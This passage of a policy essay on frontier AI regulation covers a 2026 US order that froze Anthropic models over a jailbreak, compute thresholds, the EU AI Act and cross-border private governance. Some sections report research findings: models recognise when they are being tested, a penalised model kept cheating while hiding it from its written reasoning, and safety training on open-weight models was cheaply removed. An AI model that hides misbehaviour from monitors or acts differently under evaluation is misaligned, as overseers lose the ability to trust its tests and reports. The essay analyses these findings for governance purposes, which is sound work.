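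A law could keep some of that speed while limiting the loosening. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, drawing on what the best developers already do. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but could not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. Developers could still change anything above the minimum at any time.

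### The order that froze Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government took a frontier model off the market three days after its release, even though officials had struggled to agree on a general policy. They had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory a testing program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House abruptly postponed an executive order in late May, and Trump signed a nearly identical one on June 2, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

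The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part of the order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

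Anthropic released two models a week later, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with the White House on June 11.

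Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In three calls with them, Amodei argued that they had misunderstood the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

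Commerce could act so quickly because it apparently used a power Congress had already given it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export control law allows the department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

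The government began to reverse itself two weeks later. On June 26 it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Few agencies could match that speed, but Anthropic took Fable offline only when it received a legal order.

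OpenAI was affected almost at once, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios described this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the release on June 26 with a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026), and shared their names with the government. The company called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default", as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

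CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI scheduled the public release for July 9. A person familiar with the talks told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally right, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its two newest models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

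### What the speed cost

Outsiders can't tell whether the order stopped a serious danger. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the government did not publish the letter or its reasons, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

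The two sides also lacked an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had none and started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

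If Anthropic is right about the Amazon technique, the first would score low. Developers had known for years that users could jailbreak their models, and they could have agreed on such a scale without waiting for Congress. They did not do so in time, even though they were able to write rules quickly.

Developers also had no way to plan for the order. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody had expected it, even though Anthropic and other developers had discussed cyber risks with officials many times. Roytburg and Nolan describe critics who warned that a system without published criteria or appeals lets officials favor some companies over others. That concern was hard to dismiss, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and, as Rozenshtein notes, the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. Hassabis called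 the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

The legal basis may not survive a challenge either. Export controls are designed for things that cross a border, but Anthropic's model weights stay on American servers while foreigners use the model remotely, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. An essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on whether such access counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but another developer might sue and win.

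The American government therefore enforced and tested quickly, but was slow to write the general rule that should have guided both. Self-governance is one way to fix that, and ARI's plan is another. It would let named senior officials halt a dangerous release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, officials could have taken Fable offline just as fast on June 12, and would have had until the following Monday afternoon to ask a court for an extension.

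## Would prescriptive rules lock in outdated safety techniques?

Even a law passed in time can become outdated. If legislators write the current best safety method into a statute, companies may have to keep using it after engineers have found a better one. How serious that risk is depends on the kind of rule they write.

### Three ways to write one duty

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a company's work at which the state intervenes. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, names the method or technology a company must use. A performance-based rule sets the result a company must reach and lets it choose the method. A management-based rule requires a company to make and follow its own plan for controlling risk.

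For example, a legislature that wanted to stop a model from helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen could write any of these:

| Type of rule | What it might require | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A filter that screens every biology question before the model answers | Whether the filter is running |
| Performance-based | A trial in which novices with the model do no better on set laboratory tasks than novices with only a search engine | The results of the trial |
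| Management-based | A plan that identifies how the model could help an attacker, chooses safeguards, tests them and corrects failures | Whether the plan is sound and the company follows it |

Coglianese and Lazer think prescriptive rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable. Performance-based rules suit problems whose results a regulator can measure cheaply. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. The few leading developers work in broadly similar ways, but their methods change quickly, and the most important result, avoiding a catastrophe, is hard to measure.

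The weakness of a duty to plan is that a developer may not carry out its plan. Suppose studying a risk costs a developer $2 million, and it expects to gain only $1 million from what it learns. It won't do the study unless the law requires it. If the study reveals a safeguard that saves $3 million in fraud losses, the developer will adopt it voluntarily. But if the safeguard would cost $50 million in lost sales, the developer will write the plan and ignore it, unless it expects a penalty of more than $50 million. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

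### How a method gets locked in

Suppose a statute of 2024 had required the biology filter. Lock-in would happen in four steps:

1. The filter enters the text of the law.
2. Companies build filters, hire staff to document them and buy tools from vendors, who now have a reason to defend the rule.
3. Auditors look for a filter because it is easy to find, and courts come to treat having one as sufficient care.
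4. Researchers develop something better, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it, but a company that adopts it gets no credit and must still run the filter.

If the filter costs $10 million a year and the better method costs $8 million, a company free to switch would save $2 million a year. Under the statute it would have to pay for both, so adopting the better method would add $8 million a year. Fewer companies would then try it, and the regulator would see less evidence that its rule was out of date.

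American meat inspection shows how long a method can survive in law. Statutes from the early twentieth century require federal inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell, or "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996, as Coglianese and Lazer recount, the Department of Agriculture added a management-based rule that requires each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point and keep records. The older inspection requirement remained in force, and when the department tried to let plant employees examine carcasses under federal oversight, an appeals court ruled in 2000 that the statutes required government inspectors to do it themselves.

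American courts don't usually treat compliance with a regulation as a complete defense. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, a company that obeyed a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. A developer that ran only the required filter could therefore lose a lawsuit, which gives developers a reason to do more than the rule requires. A legislative safe harbor, meaning legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard, removes that reason. If the safe harbor is tied to one named method, it is especially likely to lock that method in.

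The law can also accept substitutes. The FAA may certify an aircraft that departs from a design rule if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. This works only if the regulator has staff who can judge whether a substitute is equally safe.

The danger of lock-in is a reason to let developers write technical rules, but it doesn't justify letting them check or enforce their own compliance. The same is true of the arguments from expertise and speed.

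### Three rules a legislator might have written in 2024

A threshold based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, was the most likely of the three because governments had already adopted it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶. Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

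But developers keep learning to do more with less. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over two years, the reduction would be

3² = 9 at the low end and 60² = 3,600 at the high end.

An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would therefore take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 on the slowest estimate, and about 2.8 × 10²² on the fastest. The range is so wide that a legislator could not have scheduled the right reductions.

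Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question, called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasoned longer or made repeated attempts. None of the thresholds it reviewed attached any duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. It also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

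The same number can also cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, including several well behind the frontier. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) criticizes compute counts for both errors. Google would still use 10²⁶ as a placeholder until NIST or a new industry body developed a test of dangerous capabilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That would track ability better, but a developer cannot know before release how much computing time its customers will buy.

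The threshold is outdated, but it's also the easiest of the three rules to fix. It determines whom a law covers and doesn't specify how to make a model safe. The European Commission can change the number, and it can also designate a model that falls below it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

A legal limit on a specific benchmark score would have fared worse. *Cybench*, published by Zhang, Perry and colleagues in August 2024, tested models on 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the best model solved 17.5 percent without guidance. A legislator might reasonably have banned the release of any model that solved more than half. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, given repeated attempts, solved nearly all the tasks the company ran. By then the ban would have covered ordinary commercial models, whatever safeguards their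 developers had added, and lawmakers would have had to repeal it or stop enforcing it.

A refusal benchmark written into law would become outdated. If the law required a model to refuse 95 percent of a published list of dangerous requests, developers could train on the list until every model passed, and the score would no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

Secret questions help with that problem, but they don't address models' growing ability to recognize a test, as reported by Bengio and colleagues. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model may therefore pass because it is safe or because it noticed the test, and a fixed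 pass mark does not distinguish the two.

The third rule would have relied on a model's written reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in words before it answers, and suggested that reading those words might reveal bad intentions. A legislator could have accepted clean reasoning as evidence of safety. By March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that the method was useful but fragile. When they penalized a model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehavior. A rule that still accepted clean reasoning as proof of safety would be giving developers credit for weaker evidence.

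A different prescriptive rule might have helped, however. Training choices can make reasoning less informative, so a law could have required developers to keep it readable, or at least to measure any loss before release. Without such a law, competitive pressure might lead developers to give up a useful safeguard for a small gain in performance. The law would deliberately lock in readable reasoning, so developers might have to forgo a design that was harder to read but safer in other ways.

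### What happened in older industries

American nuclear regulation is good evidence for the critics. Regulators at first imposed detailed requirements on power plants. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward a less specific approach from the 1990s because the old requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. Fire protection is a typical case. After a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975, the commission wrote rules in 1980 that required, for example, 20 feet of separation between certain backup cables, or fire barriers instead. It did not offer operators a general alternative, based on calculating which fires posed the greatest danger, until 2004.

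Power-station scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, show more exactly how prescriptive rules affect invention. From the late 1970s, federal rules in effect required new coal plants to install them, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) compared patents with plant data and found that, before 1990, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. After Congress replaced the approach with tradable pollution permits, a plant could profit from every extra ton it removed, and new scrubbers removed more. Inventors had filed more scrubber patents under the old rules, but the mandate had directed much of their work toward meeting a fixed requirement at lower cost.

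Car exhaust is the standard counterexample. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, although no car on the market could meet that limit. Carmakers won several delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and both original limits were in force by 1981. Law can therefore push safety technology ahead of current practice. However, Congress set a performance limit instead of requiring a particular device, and regulators could measure the gases at the tailpipe, whereas nobody has an equally direct measure of whether a frontier model is safe.

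Performance-based rules avoid locking in a method, but they can lock in a test, and even a tailpipe test can mislead. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognize tests without its developer intending it.

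### Are real AI laws prescriptive?

The European Union's AI Act regulates frontier developers mostly through management-based rules. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name any.

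Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with industry and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026). A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, so the law leaves room for other methods.

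Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes its own framework, sets risk tiers, decides which risks are acceptable and reassesses the framework at least once a year. The chapter also lists security measures but accepts alternatives that meet the same objectives. It does prescribe deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm, but these are unlikely to go out of date when model design changes.

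The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. This handles lock-in well because developers' duties grow as researchers learn more, without a new vote. If one company showed that removing dangerous training data worked better than filtering questions, regulators could ask the others why they had not considered doing the same. The Code also encourages wider adoption of cheaper methods that work at least as well.

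The phrase also has drawbacks. A developer can't be sure in advance what a regulator will consider state of the art, and much of the relevant research comes from the developers themselves. If they stopped publishing it, outsiders would have trouble showing that the state of the art had advanced. The Commission's approval could also encourage companies to treat the Code's list as sufficient, which is the third step of lock-in.

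Lawmakers have other ways to keep a statute current, and each can fail:

- A review clause orders officials to reconsider a rule on a schedule. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but a review changes nothing unless lawmakers or officials act on it.
- A sunset ends a rule unless legislators renew it. That removes obsolete rules, but it can remove useful ones as well. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.
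- A delegated update lets an agency change technical details without a new statute. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) describes a recent example, in which legislators gave the Commission until August 2027 to specify where existing product-safety law can replace some of the Act's duties.

Delegation is probably the most useful of these for frontier AI, since it allows rules to be updated when the evidence changes rather than on fixed dates. It also gives unelected officials more power, so the statute should specify the goal and which details they may change.

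### When should principles become rules?

Schuett and colleagues want regulation to become more specific as knowledge improves. They would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers interpret them. Governments would meanwhile hire staff who can judge those interpretations. As best practices emerged, regulators would turn more of them into rules.

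They don't think every duty should start vague. Before making a requirement specific, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behavior reduces it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. Applied to nine safety practices, these questions gave different answers:

- Rules on what developers must disclose could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.
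- Security rules fall in the middle. AI brings new weaknesses, but national security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets.
- Rules on testing for dangerous capabilities should stay broad. Drawing out a model's full abilities takes techniques that differ from one model to the next, and its own developer usually knows them best.

Developments since 2024 support that last judgment in particular, as Cybench and the growing problem of models recognizing tests show, but they don't support leaving developers unsupervised. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's and that a regulator can judge a safety plan more easily than it can write one. If the regulator can't judge the plan either, each developer decides for itself what a duty to keep risk "acceptable" means, which would be very close to self-governance. This is a practical worry in the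 United States because CAISI's budget is small.

American nuclear regulation went the other way, from specific rules toward principles. Schuett and colleagues say it began with specific rules partly because the technology's military origins gave early regulators more expertise than the industry had. In AI, companies have had more expertise than regulators from the start.

Safety engineers also disagree about how far to move toward rules. Some AI researchers want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and have suggested turning successful arguments into hard standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that a safety case should change throughout a system's life, and that its value comes from fitting a particular system and setting. But the paper also warns of "paper safety",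 in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Flexible rules can therefore lead to box-ticking too, if nobody competent challenges the argument.

### Voluntary frameworks can freeze early choices too

The basic design of frontier safety frameworks spread before anyone knew how well it worked. METR developed the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds, and Anthropic published the first such policy. Schuett and colleagues note that Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt such policies. The EU Code later built on the same structure, and Google now proposes requiring every American frontier developer to use tiered risk thresholds.

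Some of that copying is useful, because outsiders can compare companies more easily if their policies have similar parts. But copying also spreads any mistakes in the original. Feakins and colleagues describe this happening with safety cases. Researchers at AISI built templates directly on one early paper, and the International AI Safety Report used that paper and another to define the term. Feakins and colleagues think this early work focused too much on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aviation engineers start building the safety argument when they make the first design decisions, because a successful test flight alone would not show that an aircraft was safe.

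No statute caused that narrowing. A company can abandon a voluntary method more easily than one required by law, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026. But it may hesitate if its customers, auditors and rivals all expect the familiar format. Legislators who copy a framework into law make it even harder to change. They can limit this effect by requiring developers to have a framework without fixing its thresholds, as California did in its frontier safety statute, SB 53.

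## How far do company policies reach across borders?

SB 53 binds only developers under California's jurisdiction, whereas a developer's own policy can bind all its customers, wherever they live. Advocates of self-governance conclude that companies can set common rules for a technology people use in nearly every country, while governments would first have to negotiate a treaty.

### How one company's decision takes effect worldwide

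Frontier models are so expensive to train that a developer normally builds one and offers it everywhere. If the developer trains it to refuse questions about growing a pathogen, users in Nigeria and the United States get the same refusal. Filters on the developer's servers also apply in every country, because every request passes through them.

Contracts extend the rules to people who never deal with the developer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers individuals who use its apps, businesses that build products on its models, customers who buy access through cloud companies, and the people who use those customers' products. Some rules apply whatever the local law is, such as the one that counts anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". Others set a minimum that local law can raise. A business that uses Anthropic's Claude models to screen job applicants must have a qualified person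 review the results, and must also obey any stricter local rule.

A developer can also refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic does not sell in China and some other places, and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any business more than half owned by companies from those places, wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would lose access even if Singapore's law allowed the sale.

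Some people in China get around blocks on American chatbots by using VPNs, which disguise their location, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Blocking narrows the reach of the developer's safety rules. The absence of ChatGPT has spurred the growth of Chinese models, and OpenAI's policies don't apply to people who use those instead.

### A worked example

Imagine a software company, somewhere outside Europe, that builds a tool on Claude for sorting social media posts. A ministry hires it to find posts that insult the president, which local law forbids. Anthropic bars customers from using its models to pick out content for a government to censor, so its rule conflicts with a project that is perfectly legal where it takes place. Under the policy and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, events would run roughly as follows:

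1. The company accepts the terms, which include the usage policy. Because it is outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, its contract is with Anthropic's American parent company, under California law.
2. The ministry's staff, as users of the company's product, must also keep to the policy.
3. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use. It can ask the company who it is and what it is doing, and the company must cooperate with reasonable requests.
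4. If the team suspects a breach, it can warn the company or slow, suspend or end its access. It does not need a court order, and the terms exclude compensation for losses from a suspension.
5. If the company objects, the two sides have 45 days to settle the dispute informally. After that, either can take it to private arbitration, in English, in San Francisco.

Anthropic can stop a project in another country more easily than most governments could. It wrote the rule, checks whether customers follow it, enforces it, and can change the terms on 30 days' notice.

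But the policy allows ordinary content moderation, so the outcome depends on whether Anthropic judges the ministry's project to be moderation or censorship. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, so a powerful state may be able to negotiate terms that a small company can't. And the ministry can still move the work to another developer's model, which Anthropic's policy doesn't cover.

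### When one country's law changes conduct elsewhere

Laws can also apply across borders. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their AI systems. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) puts the highest fines at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Companies sometimes go further than such a law requires and apply the European rule to all their customers, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect.

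*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies adopt the European standard worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. Brazil's 2020 data-protection law, which drew on the EU's, is an example of the de jure effect. The de facto effect is likely only if companies can't easily give up the European market and can't cheaply make a separate version for it.

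Frontier AI meets the condition about separate versions only in part. A developer that tests a model for biological dangers before offering it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, because the weights are the same. Extending that duty to the rest of the world costs almost nothing. But if a European rule limits which features a chatbot may have, the developer can switch those features off for European users alone. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly judged the likelihood of an effect separately for different kinds of systems and requirements. Some American technology companies have already responded to EU rules by changing only their European services, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

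A much-quoted statistic makes the effect look larger than it is. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those citing the AI Act had headquarters outside the EU. However, Hajdari also reports that only 13 percent of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and that 53 percent of that group cited the Act. The number of foreign companies citing it is therefore about

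2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or 3 percent of the sample. Some of these companies sell in Europe and may have to comply anyway, and a company can cite a law without following it.

Frontier developers are more exposed to European law than most companies. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all aligned themselves with at least parts of the EU's Code of Practice. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer's compliance staff can write their first safety report under the Code for Europe alone, or in a form that regulators elsewhere could also use. If they choose the broader form, a country without its own AI law could benefit from evidence that only Europe had the power to demand.

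Crum still doubts that the Act will become a world standard. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so he expects governments to try different approaches and copy selectively from one another. Even so, reach is a poor reason to prefer self-governance to regulation by a lawmaker the size of the EU, which can also change conduct abroad and can impose fines. The argument is stronger when the lawmaker is a small country, because a developer could afford to leave its market.

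### When do private rules spread, and who shapes them?

Political scientists use the term transnational private governance for rules made by private bodies that apply across national borders. They studied it in accounting, manufacturing and forestry long before frontier AI existed.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), surveyed companies about the private organizations that write international accounting and product standards. Companies' influence depended on institutions at home as well as technical expertise. They had more influence when those institutions told them early about a coming standard and gave them a single voice in the negotiations. In product standards, this favored Europeans, who worked through one national body per country, over Americans, whose many standards organizations competed. Americans had the advantage in accounting, where the United States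 had the more centralized system.

Government support also helped these rules spread. A private board writes international accounting standards, but the EU has required listed companies to use them in their consolidated accounts since 2005. Private rules that seem to have spread without government help may have relied on legislation.

*The Governance Triangle* (2009), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, lists four requirements for running a private standard: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry out the work. Abbott and Snidal argued that no single group, whether governments, companies or campaigning organizations, has all four. Companies have expertise and can put a rule into practice, but they aren't independent of their own interests and don't represent the people the rule affects. This is another reason for someone outside the company to check compliance.

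Tim Bartley's *Rules without Rights* (2018) compares private certification of forests and factories in Indonesia and China, and finds that national law and politics heavily influenced what a certificate meant. For example, some labor standards promise workers the freedom to form a union, but Chinese law does not permit unions outside the official federation. Auditors could certify a Chinese factory under those standards only by accepting a weaker substitute. Identically worded rules can therefore protect people very differently in different countries.

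### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The gene-synthesis industry closely parallels frontier AI because it also sells a useful product that could help someone cause an epidemic. Customers send a genetic sequence online, and a provider makes the DNA and ships it. Without safeguards, someone could order parts of a dangerous virus.

On November 19, 2009, the five largest gene synthesis providers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a common screening protocol (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*, 2009). In outline, a provider compares each order with known dangerous sequences, has an expert examine any match, and asks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. The provider can then refuse the order. Members apply the protocol in several countries and agreed on it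 without a treaty.

The consortium's five founding companies claimed in their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. But Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reported that there were 40 to 50 gene-synthesis companies worldwide, so 35 to 45 were outside the consortium.

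Market share can be a misleading measure of protection. If someone chose a provider at random, in proportion to capacity, a consortium member would screen the order 80 percent of the time. But an attacker who knew which providers did no screening would go to one of them, and the consortium's 80 percent share would offer no protection. Raising coverage to 95 percent would help little unless the remaining companies were hard to find or lacked the equipment to make what the attacker wanted.

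Some outsiders screen as well. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says many providers screen voluntarily. But it also says that screening can be slow, expensive and technically difficult, and that "glaring gaps remain". In 2020 it began work with the World Economic Forum on a shared screening tool for providers worldwide. Such a tool could persuade a company put off by the cost to start screening, but not one that wants the customers others turn away.

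Providers that do screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which they disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 providers they tried, 36 shipped the DNA. The value of a common protocol depends on how well it detects deliberate evasion, and the members had not organized this test.

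Governments have begun to pressure DNA providers to screen but have not taken over the consortium's rule. In 2024, the Biden administration decided that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen. Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025. A purchasing condition like this can give companies outside the consortium, including foreign ones, a commercial reason to adopt similar checks, but only if they have or want American customers.

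### Chinese developers' commitments

Many companies also remain outside shared AI practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum as sharing safety information, all of them American. Commitments made with governments have spread further. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including China's Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve companies worldwide had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, but none of these three Chinese signatories had.

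In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the weaknesses they found. A revised version in July 2025 added stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

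These promises resemble the first half of an American safety framework. The passages Zhang and colleagues quote from the Chinese commitments concern testing and repair, whereas the Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The closest Chinese equivalent to a full framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. They proposed "yellow lines" that would trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that could stop further development or release, and offered their proposal as a model for developers to adopt.

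Outsiders can see little of what Chinese companies do in practice. A Concordia survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the findings. A company that publishes nothing may still test carefully, but its foreign rivals cannot confirm this and may not want to slow down without confirmation.

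Chinese developers also have binding duties. Since August 2023, providers of influential public chatbots have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values". The state has focused more on content than on catastrophic risk, though its guidance now discusses weapons and loss of control. Chinese and American practice have grown more alike, partly because researchers and officials read each other's work. No American company's policy caused this directly, since a company's usage policy binds its customers, not its competitors.

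### Open-weight models and the value of delay

Most of these controls don't work for an open-weight model. Its developer can attach a license that forbids dangerous uses, but can't watch what people do on their own computers or suspend their accounts. Users can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the model. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed that they could undo most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200 per model.

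Open-weight models matter less if they are far behind the frontier. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had put the lag at about one year. Both figures are for general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous ability, such as helping with a pathogen, could be longer or shorter.

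If downloadable models lag closed ones by three months, a worldwide filter on a closed model might deny a patient attacker the most capable help for about that long. Software companies could use the time to repair weaknesses the model had found, which is one purpose of giving a powerful hacking model to defenders first. The filter would also keep stopping careless or impulsive people who never looked for an alternative. But a developer can't honestly describe its policy as a global limit on an ability that anyone will soon be able to download.

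### When a state overrides the policy

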